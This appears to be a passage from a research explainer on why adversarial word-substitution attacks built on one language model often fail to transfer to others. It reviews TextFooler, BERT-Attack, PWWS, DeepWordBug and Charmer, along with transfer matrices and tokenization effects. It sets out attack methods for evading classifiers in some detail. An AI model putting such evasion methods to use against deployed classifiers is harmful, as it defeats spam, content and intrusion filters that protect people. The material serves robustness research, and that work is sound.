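# Why adversarial text attacks built on one language model often fail on others

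## How word-importance attacks work and what it means for one to transfer

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate email. An adversarial text is one that someone has altered, usually by swapping a few words, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class but a human reader would still put it in the right one. In the formal definition given by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, the classifier gives the original text x its correct label y and gives the altered text x′ some other label. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The attacks below are untargeted, though with only two classes there is no difference because only one wrong label exists.

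Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, which isn't possible with words. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out that text is symbolic and that there is no agreed measure of a small change to it. The attacker has to decide which words to change and what to put in their place. A popular approach since then has been to score every word by how much the model's confidence depends on it, then replace words starting with the highest-scoring.

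Texts built this way against one model often don't change a second model's answer. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this largely to differences in how models distribute importance over the same words. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several factors that can vary independently, and separating them requires understanding how the attack works.

### The models in an attack

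The victim model is the model that the attacker wants to fool. The source model is the one on which the attacker builds the adversarial text, and in the simplest case it is the victim itself. A target model is a different model on which someone then tries the finished text. If the text fools the target too, it has transferred. A surrogate is a source model that stands in for a victim the attacker cannot query. (Usage varies. Many papers on these attacks write "target model" for what is here the victim.)

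A query-based attack repeatedly queries the victim model while building the text. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe the usual assumptions: the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit any text and get back a prediction with a confidence score. This is a black-box attack, unlike a white-box attack, where the attacker can inspect the model's internals. These assumptions still favor the attacker. Against BERT, a widely used language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, their attack needed an average of 1,134 queries per film review in the IMDB collection, where reviews average 215 words. A service that limits queries, or returns a label without a confidence score, would block it.

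A transfer-based attack avoids the problem by constructing the text entirely on one or more source models and submitting only the finished version to the victim. The attack succeeds only if the text transfers to the victim.

### Scoring the words

Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model gives to the correct label y when it reads text x. The importance score of word i is the fall in that probability when the word disappears:

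I(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

A large positive score means the model relies on the word for its correct answer. A negative score means the word was evidence for the wrong class, so removing it makes the model more confident in the correct one. Scoring a text of n words takes n queries, plus one for the original.

Published attacks remove the word in different ways. TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, deletes it. If deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in the old one's. Gao and colleagues had earlier replaced the word with the "unknown" token that models use for words outside their vocabulary. BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), replaces it with a mask, the blank that BERT learned to fill, and measures the fall in the logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability.

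All these scores describe what happens when a word goes away. An attacker doesn't remove the word, though, but replaces it with something close in meaning, and the effect can be quite different. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built this into the ranking. Their method, PWWS, first finds for each word the permitted substitute that lowers the model's confidence most, and records the size of that fall, ΔP\*(i). It then weights this by the word's importance score S(i), which they call saliency and compute with the "unknown" token:

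H(i) = softmax(S)(i) × ΔP\*(i)

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields positive weights that sum to one. PWWS multiplies each word's softmax weight by the effect of its best substitute, but the two factors don't influence the ordering equally. Every saliency in a text is the same starting probability minus another probability, so two saliencies can differ by at most 1, and their softmax weights by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. The ratio between two substitution effects has no such limit. One word's best substitute may lower the probability by 0.40 and another's by 0.004. PWWS therefore orders words mostly by the effects of their substitutes, and the classical importance score only slightly adjusts that order. *TSCheater* (2024), an attack on Tibetan-language classifiers, still uses this formula to order syllables and words.

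### Rank, then replace

Attackers rank words because they can't try every combination of substitutes. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with five substitutes each, that is more than three and a half quadrillion. A greedy procedure, which settles one word at a time and never revisits it, makes the number of queries proportional to W × T.

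TextFooler scores all the words, sorts them, and drops function words such as "the" and "when". It takes the highest-scoring word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors that other researchers had tuned for the purpose. It keeps those with the same part of speech, then uses a separate sentence-comparison model to keep only those that leave the sentence close to the original. It tries each remaining substitute on the victim model. If any cause an error, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowered the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

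BERT-Attack follows the same basic procedure, but it considers only a fixed share of the words, those ranked most important, and it gets its substitutes from BERT, which proposes words that fit the context. The resulting sentences are fluent but less certain to keep their meaning, since an antonym often fits the context just as well. (For sentiment tasks, the method filters out antonyms with a dictionary.) *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) leaves BERT-Attack out of its experiments because the method can't guarantee that its substitutes are synonyms. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary of English synonyms, and swaps names for other names of the same type. It chooses every substitute in advance on the unaltered text, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose as they go. None of the three recomputes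 the ranking after a replacement, even though each replacement changes the context of the remaining words.

In published tests, ranking words by importance contributes much more to an attack's success when the share of words changed is held constant than when the attack can keep trying. Jin and colleagues made TextFooler choose words at random while keeping its modification rate, the share of words it changes, the same. The full attack had cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%; with random words, accuracy stayed at 68.3%. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) also randomised the order, but let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. It made nine comparisons on BERT, crossing three datasets with three sources of substitutes. In eight of them, ranking by deletion gained fewer than five percentage points of success over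 random order, and in one of those eight it did slightly worse. The exception was a gain of about 20 points on long Yelp reviews. The random attacks also changed more words; in one of the Yelp comparisons, they changed 8.2% of the text, against 6.9% with ranking.

Ranking words by importance mainly reduces the number of changes an attack needs to cause an error. Attacks can also succeed without following that order, but they need more changes. In the BERT-Attack paper, Li and colleagues tried changing the least important words first on short sentence pairs from a language-inference dataset. BERT's accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, though the normal order lowered it to 7.9% with fewer changes.

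Knowing how substitutes affect the model can help an attack more than knowing how deletions do. In the clearest case that Yoo and colleagues report, on short film reviews, attacks on BERT succeeded 48.8% of the time with words in random order, 53.6% with the deletion ranking, and 73.6% with the PWWS ranking. The gap was much smaller in their other comparisons, and in this one PWWS used more than three times as many queries as the deletion ranking. Still, this is an early sign that the importance score leaves out something that matters to the attack.

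### An invented example

Two imaginary models, A and B, both rate the review "A dull plot saved by superb acting" positive with a probability of 0.90. The figures in the table are invented, and the table leaves out the review's two function words.

| Word | Importance on A | Importance on B |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| saved | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| acting | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| plot | 0.01 | 0.02 |
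| dull | −0.05 | −0.06 |

An attacker who uses A as the source starts by replacing "superb". Suppose the best permitted near-synonym lowers A's positive score from 0.90 to 0.42. That is below one half, so A now classifies the review as negative and the attack stops after one replacement. The attacker then tries the altered text on B. B's score drops only from 0.90 to 0.82, so B still classifies the review as positive and the attack has not transferred.

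The two models rank the words slightly differently, but word ranking is only one of at least four model properties that affect whether the attack transfers.

The importance ranking orders the words by score. "Superb" ranks first for A and "saved" for B, while "plot" and "dull" rank last for both.

Concentration is how much of the total importance falls on a few words. The positive scores on A add up to 0.59, and "superb" accounts for 0.45 of that, or 76%. On B they add up to 0.42, and the top word accounts for 43%, so A's distribution is sharper than B's. Two models can rank the words in exactly the same order and still differ in concentration.

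The substitution effect is the fall in confidence when a particular substitute replaces a word. For "superb" it is 0.48 on A and 0.08 on B. On A it is slightly larger than the deletion score, which can happen because the substitute may itself be some evidence for the wrong class.

The distance to the decision boundary is, in this two-class case, the amount of confidence that a model can lose before its answer changes. Here it is 0.40 for both models. (Researchers also use the phrase for a distance in the space of inputs, which is harder to measure for text.)

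Only the last two determine whether the finished text fools B. The text fools B exactly when its substitutions together lower B's confidence enough to change its prediction. Here they lowered it by 0.08, and a drop of 0.40 was needed. B's importance scores are not part of this condition, and A's matter only because they determined which word the attacker changed.

Two variations on the example show this. A model C could have exactly A's importance scores but have learned that the chosen substitute is also high praise. C might then end at 0.82, as B did, and the attack would fail even though A and C rank the words identically. A model D could have B's scores and B's response to the substitute but start at 0.55 because the review is hard for it to classify. The same loss of 0.08 would take D to 0.47, and the attack would transfer even though D's ranking differs from A's exactly as B's does.

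Word importance still matters. If deleting a word barely changes a model's output, replacing it with a near-synonym will often barely change it either, and in the example B's two figures for "superb" (0.10 and 0.08) are close. If deletion scores usually predict the effects of substitution, then differences in importance between models would fairly summarize why attacks fail to transfer, but how well they predict those effects has to be tested.

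The example also shows how transfer can depend on which model the attacker uses as the source. B is harder to attack than A. If the effects of deletions simply added up, which they need not, removing B's three most important words would lower its score by 0.40 and leave it exactly on the boundary. An attack on B would probably have to change several words, likely including "superb". Since swapping "superb" is enough by itself to fool A, the text built on B could well fool A too, while the text built on A doesn't fool B. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry between real models. A single measure of how well two rankings agree can't account for it, because the agreement is the same in both directions.

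### Measuring agreement between rankings

The most common such number is Spearman's rank correlation. One replaces each score by its rank, takes for every word the difference d between its two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the example "superb" is first on A and third on B, "saved" is second and first, "acting" third and second, and the others match. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

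The attack didn't transfer despite this seemingly solid agreement. With only five words, the agreement isn't strong evidence that the models are related, since 14 of the 120 possible orderings would agree with A's at least as well. In long texts, the problem is that Spearman's measure gives every position the same weight, while an attack focuses on the words at the top of the list. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words to fool BERT, or roughly 13 of the 215 words in an average review. A correlation over all 215 mostly describes words that the attack never changes, many of them with scores so near zero that their order may be noise.

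Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-scoring words on each model. It is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one, a ratio called the Jaccard index. In the example, the overlap is 0 for k = 1 because the top words differ. For k = 2, the sets are {superb, saved} and {saved, acting}, which share one word out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. For k = 3, both sets contain the same words and the overlap is 1. The overlap expected by chance also depends on k and the length of the text. Two random orderings of five words would give an average overlap of 0.46 at k = 3, while two random orderings of 215 words would give about 0.02 at k = 10. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without k and the text length.

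Both measures also discard the sizes of the scores, so they don't capture how concentrated the scores are. If "superb" had scored 0.11 on A instead of 0.45, neither measure would have changed.

### Counting transfers

The attack success rate is the share of texts correctly classified by the source model, the one used to build the attack, that the attack makes it misclassify. The transfer rate is the share of those successful adversarial texts that also fool the target model. Suppose the source model classifies 1,000 texts correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 900 of them, for a success rate of 90%. If the target model misclassifies 180 of those 900 adversarial texts, the transfer rate is 20%. Dividing by the original 1,000 would instead give 18%, and reporting the target's accuracy on the 900 would give 80%.

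Published papers use all of these conventions, or close variants. Yuan and colleagues took 500 texts that had fooled the source model and measured the share that the target also misclassified, which is a transfer rate in the strict sense. Jin and colleagues and the BERT-Attack paper report the target's accuracy on the replayed texts, so a high number means poor transfer. Ren and colleagues do the same, and define transferability as the ability to lower another model's accuracy. *TF-Attack* labels its replay results "Attack Success Rate", a term most papers reserve for results on the source model.

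A transfer rate also needs a baseline, because some targets err easily on any unusual text. Some would also have gotten the original text wrong, which inflates the rate unless the experimenters remove such texts first. Yuan and colleagues therefore measure a base transfer rate. They train two copies of the target with the same design and data but different random starting values, build attacks on one copy, and try them on the other. In their illustration, 70% of the texts built on some source fool one target and 50% fool another, so transfer to the first looks better. But if the targets' base rates are 90% and 60%, the order reverses, because the first falls 20 points short of its base rate and the second only 10. The base rate is also useful for studying importance rankings. Since the two copies differ only through randomness in training, a difference in design cannot explain why some attacks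 fail to transfer between them.

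## What happens when attacks made on one model are replayed on others

Researchers measure transfer by building adversarial texts on several source models, submitting the finished texts to other models, and counting the errors. They usually put the results in a grid called a transfer matrix, with one cell for each pairing of a source with a target. *TF-Attack* (2024) starts from such a grid to argue that word importance is to blame for failed transfers.

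### BERT-Attack on film reviews

In that paper, Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on five classifiers of IMDB film reviews: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short, informative runs of words; an LSTM, which processes words in order and keeps a running memory of them; BERT; and two openly available large language models, LLaMA and Baichuan. They then replayed the adversarial texts from each model on the other four and on ChatGPT. None of these models is recent. The LLaMA model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 which they fine-tuned for the task, classified 96.95% of the unaltered test reviews correctly.

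The table shows attack success rates in percent. Each column is the model used to build the attack texts, and each row is the model on which those texts were tested. The averages exclude cases where both are the same model.

| Tested on | Built on CNN | Built on LSTM | Built on BERT | Built on LLaMA | Built on Baichuan | Average as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94.7 | 22.9 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
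| LSTM | 17.3 | 94.1 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| BERT | 12.6 | 14.6 | 91.0 | 16.6 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA | 12.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 86.1 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| Baichuan | 21.8 | 24.0 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 89.3 | 23.2 |
| ChatGPT | 11.2 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Average as source | 15.0 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 18.5 | |

The attack succeeds 86.1% to 94.7% of the time on the model it was built on, but 8.7% to 27.2% of the time on other models. On ChatGPT, it succeeds 11.2% to 16.2% of the time.

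The averages here are recomputed from the cells because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match its cells. Most of the discrepancies are small, but BERT's average as a source is printed as 18.0 and comes to 16.0, which moves it from almost level with Baichuan to below the LSTM. This matters a little because Jin and colleagues reported in the TextFooler paper that texts built on their most accurate model, BERT, transferred best. The recomputed averages don't show that result for BERT, but they don't refute it either, since the experiment used about 1,000 reviews and chance alone could move a single cell by roughly two points in either direction.

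Texts built on LLaMA, the hardest of the five models to attack directly, transfer best, and texts built on the CNN, the easiest, transfer worst. The source averages aren't strictly comparable, since each leaves out a different target, but the sources rank in the same order in the ChatGPT row, where all five are tested on the same model.

One likely reason, as in the invented example above, is that an attack has to change more words before a resistant model errs. The matrix doesn't include modification rates for BERT-Attack, but Li and colleagues report that their own attack changed 9.1% of the words on the CNN and 13.1% on LLaMA, with the other models in between. Five source models are too few to establish the link.

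The choice of target matters more than the choice of source. Averages range from 15.0 to 20.7 across source models and from 11.6 to 23.2 across target models. Baichuan is the second hardest model to attack directly, yet replayed texts fool it more often than they fool any other model. So, at least in this small group, a model's resistance to attacks built on it is a poor guide to its resistance to attacks built on other models.

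### The same two models in both directions

To explain the low transfer rates, the *TF-Attack* paper compares importance scores for the same sentence on BERT, where a few words stand out, and on LLaMA, where the scores hardly differ. But texts built on LLaMA fool BERT 16.6% of the time, while texts built on BERT fool LLaMA only 8.7% of the time. The models' disagreement about which words matter is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why one rate is nearly twice the other.

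Attacks could transfer better from LLaMA to BERT than from BERT to LLaMA because the two models differ in how many words they rely on. If LLaMA spreads its reliance over many words, an attack on it has to change many of them, and some of those will probably matter to BERT as well. An attack on BERT can stop after changing the few words that BERT depends on, which may be a small part of what LLaMA uses. Word importance would then still help explain why attacks fail, but the reason would be how many words each model relies on, rather than that each relies on different words. LLaMA could also be a more robust classifier. It is the hardest target for texts from the LSTM and from BERT, and the second hardest, after ChatGPT, for texts from the CNN and Baichuan.

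### Transfer depends on the task

The original papers on TextFooler and BERT-Attack both include replay tests. In the TextFooler paper, Jin and colleagues found "a moderate degree of transferability" between models, with more transfer in textual entailment than in ordinary classification. In an entailment task, the model labels a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Li and colleagues found the same difference between tasks in the BERT-Attack paper. The two attacks find their substitutes in different ways, so the difference probably doesn't come from one method of choosing them.

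*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap between tasks. Its attack, Charmer, edits single characters. It first disturbs every position in the text, usually by putting a space there, and keeps the 20 positions where this harms the model's answer most. It then tries every permitted character at those positions and makes the most damaging edit. Unlike TextFooler and BERT-Attack, Charmer ranks the positions again before each new edit, but it still searches only the highest-ranked ones.

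The Charmer attack, when built directly against BERT, succeeded on every text from MNLI, an entailment dataset, with an average of 1.1 character edits. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, it succeeded on 98.5% of texts, with an average of 3.7 edits. The altered texts succeeded much less often when replayed on other models. The highest transfer success rate was 55.48%, for MNLI texts built on BERT and replayed on RoBERTa, a model with the same basic design and a different training recipe. On AG News, no combination of models exceeded 9.77%, either for Charmer or for TextFooler, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues replayed for comparison.

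Differences between the models alone don't obviously explain why close relatives share weaknesses on sentence pairs but hardly at all on news. Related models may well rely on more of the same words in a short sentence, where there are fewer to choose from. But length can't be the full explanation, because IMDB reviews are several times as long as AG News items, and yet nearly every cell of the BERT-Attack matrix is above Charmer's best result on AG News. The attacks differ, so this is only a rough comparison. News articles may also contain more redundant clues to their topic. An article about football can lose one football word and still have plenty of others that place it under sports.

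Another explanation for the entailment figures is that some edits may have changed the correct answer, since whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single word. In one of the altered MNLI sentences that Abad Rocamora and colleagues reproduce, "incapable" replaces "able", which reverses the meaning. They also cite other researchers' finding that 56.5% of the texts from one word-level attack had changed in meaning. If the correct answer has changed, a good model should change its answer too, but a replay experiment would count this as a successful transfer. It is unclear how much of the gap between tasks this explains, and finding out would require people to relabel the altered texts.

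Even within one kind of task, results vary widely. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes an attack that uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions of a text in play. BERT misclassified all the texts that the attack built against it from Yelp reviews, and an LSTM misclassified 47.5% of the same texts. The corresponding figure in the BERT-Attack matrix, for IMDB reviews, is 19.4%. Both datasets consist of long reviews with two labels, but the experiments used different datasets, attacks, LSTMs and ways of counting, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these.

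### An attack that transferred well

The clearest exception to poor transfer is also the oldest of these results, a 2018 paper in which Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells the most important words by changing a letter or two. The four models were all word-level LSTMs. Two read the text in one direction and two in both, and within each pair one began training with random word vectors and the other with a published set called GloVe. When texts altered to fool one model were replayed on another, accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. If the changes only turned correct answers into errors and never the reverse, the attack transferred on between 44% and 78% of the texts that had been classified correctly.

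The researchers ranked the words for this test by a score with two parts. The first is how much the model's output changes when a word is added to the end of the text that precedes it. The second is how much the output changes when the word is added to the start of the text that follows it. This score differs from simple deletion, but it also comes from the source model alone. If a source-specific ranking were enough to stop a text from transferring, these texts should have failed too.

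DeepWordBug's attacks had an advantage because the models were closely related. DeepWordBug also doesn't stop when the source model errs, and in this test it kept misspelling words until it had used a fixed allowance of 30 character edits. The transfer results aren't labeled with a dataset, but they probably come from AG News, the only one of the paper's eight datasets with a starting accuracy near 90%. Those texts averaged about 41 words, so 30 one-letter substitutions could have misspelled almost three quarters of the words in a typical text. Charmer, by contrast, stopped as soon as BERT gave a wrong answer, and averaged fewer than four edits in its AG News texts for BERT.

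The misspellings also matter because word-level models like these map a misspelled word to the "unknown" token. Whichever letter DeepWordBug changes, the word effectively disappears for all four models. Unless the misspelling is another real word, the effect of substituting a word is therefore nearly the same as its importance score.

This makes DeepWordBug an unusually direct test of whether models share important words, and the result suggests that similar LSTMs do. The loss of accuracy seems to come almost entirely from which words are misspelled, rather than from making as many as 30 edits to a 41-word text. Gao and colleagues report that misspelling randomly chosen words with the same allowance lowered a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy on AG News only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while choosing words by the combined score lowered it to 24.8%. If these figures are right, the chosen words mattered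 to the other LSTMs too. However, it is surprising that misspelling so many random words had so little effect, and someone should repeat that test before relying on it heavily.

The DeepWordBug result shows that an attack can work on other models even when its word ranking was built on only one. The experiment didn't include BERT or LLaMA, so it doesn't show how closely their word rankings would match.

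### A 2026 test on language models that classify network traffic

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, preprint, July 2026) tests several attacks on newer language models, changing numbers rather than words. Li perturbed numerical descriptions of network connections, such as the number of bytes sent, and then wrote the numbers into prompts. Seven language models had to decide whether each connection was normal or some kind of network attack. Li built the perturbations on a surrogate model, XGBoost, which is a classifier made of many small decision trees. Li excluded models that did the task too badly, which left 27 combinations of a model and a dataset.

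One of the three methods is greedy: in each of ten steps, it changes the single feature that most increases the surrogate's error. Like a word attack, it targets the parts of the input that most affect the surrogate, but it searches again for the best feature at every step. Averaged over the language models, the greedy method succeeded 0.5% of the time on the RT-IoT2022 dataset and 2.7% on HIKARI-2021. Li's other two methods estimate which way to move many features at once, and both did better than the greedy method in all 27 combinations. One of them, an estimated form of gradient ascent, averaged 54.0% on RT-IoT2022 and 30.8% on HIKARI-2021.

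All three methods used the same source model and the same targets, so differences between models can't by themselves explain these gaps. Li suggests that a greedy search exploits peculiarities of one model's decision boundary, while a method that changes many features finds directions that also work against other models. That is plausible, but a greedy attack can change at most ten features in its ten steps, while the others can change all 14 to 27 features under the attacker's control. As with DeepWordBug, a broader attack may transfer better simply because it changes more.

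Changing the surrogate made much less difference. In a smaller check with the gradient method, Li replaced XGBoost with a neural network and then with logistic regression, a simple linear model. Mean success over eight combinations was 50.1% with XGBoost, 49.6% with the neural network and 50.5% with logistic regression, even though the three designs use features in quite different ways.

The greedy method transferred better on another dataset, CIC-IDS-2018. It averaged 37.8% on the language models and reached 63.1% on LightGBM, a tree-based classifier whose predictions agreed with the surrogate's 98% of the time. There it even beat the gradient method. Li takes this to mean that greedy attacks need a target very similar to the source. But on RT-IoT2022, the same pair of classifiers agreed 93% of the time and greedy transfer was only 0.7%, so the dataset itself again made a large difference.

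The targets in these experiments are closer to current practice than those in the film-review matrix, but the method is less like a word attack because it adjusts numbers slightly up or down, which can't be done with words. For word attacks, the experiments are mainly useful for showing that poor transfer can come from how an attack searches, even if the source and target models stay the same.

### How to read a low cell

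Comparing percentages from different papers requires knowing their denominators. Li reports the share of examples that the target classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterward, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. A greedy result of 0.5% could therefore mean that the examples that fooled the surrogate failed to transfer, or that the method produced few such examples. The transfer rate defined above excludes the second possibility by counting only texts that fooled the surrogate.

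The *TF-Attack* paper defines success only as the decline in a model's performance after the attack, so it is unclear whether the replay included texts that had failed on the source model. The ambiguity doesn't matter much, because transfer is poor either way. If those texts were included and none of them fooled a target, the transfer rate is each cell divided by the source's own success rate, which raises the highest figure (LLaMA to Baichuan) from 27.2% to 31.6%.

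Mistakes the target model would have made without the attack can also inflate the figures. Measuring the drop in accuracy corrects for these on average, but the LSTM's 47.5% error rate on Yelp reviews is uncorrected, so the attack itself probably accounts for somewhat less than that.

A more serious gap in the film-review matrix is the lack of a base transfer rate between models of the same design. On the diagonal, the attack could query the same model it was then tested on. A second BERT, trained on the same reviews from a different random start, would presumably resist some of the texts built on the first. If it resisted half of them, much of the drop from 91% to the low values in BERT's column would be unrelated to design differences between BERT and LLaMA.

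More than 90% of the texts built on BERT apparently didn't change LLaMA's answer. Even if that figure is exact, it doesn't show how many of them failed because LLaMA didn't rely on the replaced words, and how many failed because of the particular substitutes or LLaMA's starting confidence.

BERT-Attack can replace pieces of words as well as whole words, which sometimes produces a string that is not a word, such as "enamoted" in an example from the *TF-Attack* paper. Models with different vocabularies split such a string into different pieces, and a model with a fixed list of words may treat it as an unknown token.

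In addition to its explanation based on importance, *TF-Attack* argues that an attack fits its text too closely to the source model when it judges each replacement by that model's confidence and stops at the first success. The resulting text may have only just crossed the source's decision boundary. It could fail on a target with the same importance ranking simply because that target started out slightly more confident.

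A replay experiment could separate most of these causes with a few more queries per text. The experimenters would record the target's confidence in the correct label on the original text, on the original with the attacked words masked, and on the adversarial text. If masking the words hardly changes the target's confidence, the target didn't depend on them. If masking lowers its confidence sharply but the substitutes don't, the attack failed because of the substitutes. If the substitutes also lower it, but not enough to change the label, the attack chose relevant words but stopped too soon for that target.

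## Experiments that change one property of the model at a time

BERT and LLaMA differ in size, architecture, training data and how they split text into pieces. When an adversarial text built on one fails on the other, any of these differences could be responsible. Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the causes in a study first released in 2020 and revised in 2021. They assembled a large pool of classifiers, many of which differ in only one respect, and measured how much each kind of difference reduces transfer.

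### Sixty-three classifiers and two attacks

Sixty of the 63 classifiers form a grid of ten network designs and six kinds of input. The designs are CNNs with one, two, four or six layers, and LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs with one, two or four. Four of the inputs are whole words, with word vectors that start out random or come from one of three published sets (GloVe, word2vec and fastText). The fifth is single characters. The sixth combines words and characters through ELMo, a pretrained network that computes a word's vector from its context. The other three classifiers are BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

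The grid isolates four properties: architecture, tokenization (whether the model reads words, parts of words or characters), embedding (the starting word vectors) and capacity (the number of layers). To test architecture, for example, the researchers target a two-layer, word-level LSTM with random starting vectors. They attack it with texts built on a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM that match it in everything else.

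Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of two datasets, AG News and a set of short movie reviews, then ran other models on 500 of the altered texts that had fooled the source model. They used two attacks. PWWS ranks the words in a text and replaces them in that order, while a genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered versions, combines the most damaging ones and makes random changes. Both attacks took substitutes from WordNet with the same part of speech as the original word. The original genetic attack also uses a language model to reject substitutes that don't fit the context, but Yuan and colleagues left this filter out because it would have removed about 65% of the candidates. The two attacks therefore differ mainly in how they search.

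### Correcting for fragile targets

To keep easily fooled targets from distorting the comparison, Yuan and colleagues measure how far each transfer rate falls short of the target's base transfer rate, the rate between two retrained copies of it:

gap(source → target) = base rate(target) − transfer rate(source → target)

In their earlier illustration, the gaps were 20 and 10 points, so the source was a better stand-in for the target it fooled less often.

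*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to make this correction, which is to divide the loss a transferred example causes on the target by the loss from an example built directly on the target. A direct attack can use the target itself, an advantage the base rate does not account for.

Subtracting the base rate can also hide a property's effect, because the property may lower the base rate itself. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) tests small transformers, the type of network that BERT and LLaMA also use, on numerical problems. Adversarial examples transferred less well as the number of layers rose, even between models with the same number of layers. A study that subtracts the base rate wouldn't count this decline as an effect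 of capacity.

### The order of the four properties

The table shows the average gaps, in percentage points, that Yuan and colleagues report. A larger gap means that a mismatch in that property reduces transfer more.

| Property that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | Movie reviews, PWWS | Movie reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
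| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The properties rank in the same order in all four columns, with tokenization at the top. Under the genetic attack on AG News, however, the lower three are within half a point of each other, so their order there is weak evidence without error margins.

On AG News, a tokenization mismatch reduces transfer by 28.6 points under PWWS but only 3.0 under the genetic attack, with the same models and the same source of substitutes. If differences between models alone determined how much transfer is lost, the two attacks should have lost similar amounts. The genetic attack doesn't replace words in order of importance, so the result fits the idea that using an importance ranking makes an attack depend more on its source model.

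This result also fits other explanations. Because a gap is the difference between two rates, the genetic attack's gap would also be small if even retrained copies of a model rarely shared the errors it finds. The genetic attack may also change more words. PWWS orders words mostly by the effects of their substitutes, so its large gaps aren't specifically evidence about importance scores based on deletion.

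### Transfer in opposite directions

Yuan and colleagues also report raw transfer rates between groups of models, shown here in percent for PWWS on AG News. "BERT" here means the group of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Built on | Tested on LSTM | Tested on bidirectional LSTM | Tested on CNN | Tested on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
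| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Texts built on LSTMs fool the BERT group 19.0% of the time, while texts built on the BERT group fool LSTMs 35.7% of the time. The BERT group's general resistance probably accounts for only part of this asymmetry, because its members fool each other 39.6% of the time, not much less than the 44.8% for LSTMs. LSTM texts fool the BERT group 20.6 percentage points less often than the group's own texts do, whereas BERT-group texts fool LSTMs only 9.1 points less often than LSTM texts do. This comparison is rough because each within-group rate averages over several designs.

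Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT is harder to fool with replayed texts because it is pretrained on large amounts of text, uses parts of words as tokens, and tends to rely on more words. Relying on more words could also help adversarial texts built on BERT transfer, as with LLaMA, because the attack has to change more words.

In a separate test in the same paper, PWWS could change at most 30% of the words, and it fooled BERT on only 33.2% of AG News texts, compared with 64.1% for an LSTM. At that rate, 1,000 attempts on BERT would yield about 330 successes, fewer than the 500 texts replayed in the transfer experiment. The BERT texts in that experiment may therefore have contained heavier changes, which could explain some of their success on LSTMs.

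The table doesn't clearly support the researchers' claim that texts built on BERT transfer slightly worse than others. With LSTMs as the target, BERT's 35.7% lies between the 38.7% for bidirectional LSTMs and the 34.3% for CNNs. Within the BERT group, models pretrained on more data were harder to fool with texts built on models pretrained on less, and their own texts transferred slightly better to those models.

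### Character-based models

The tokenization gap is clearest with character-based models. In PWWS attacks on AG News, texts built on word-level models fooled other word-level models 38.9% to 50.3% of the time, depending on the word vectors. They fooled character-based models only 21.4% to 22.2% of the time. Transfer from character-based to word-level models was nearly as weak, at 23.3% to 26.1%.

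Character-based models share weaknesses, since texts built on one fooled another 38.6% of the time. Texts built on the BERT group, whose models take parts of words as input, fooled character-based models 32.8% of the time, more often than texts built on word-level models did. Texts built on character-based models fooled the BERT group 18.6% of the time.

### How tokenization can change the effect of a substitute

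If an attacker replaces "superb" with a rare synonym, the effect depends on how the model converts the new word into input it can process.

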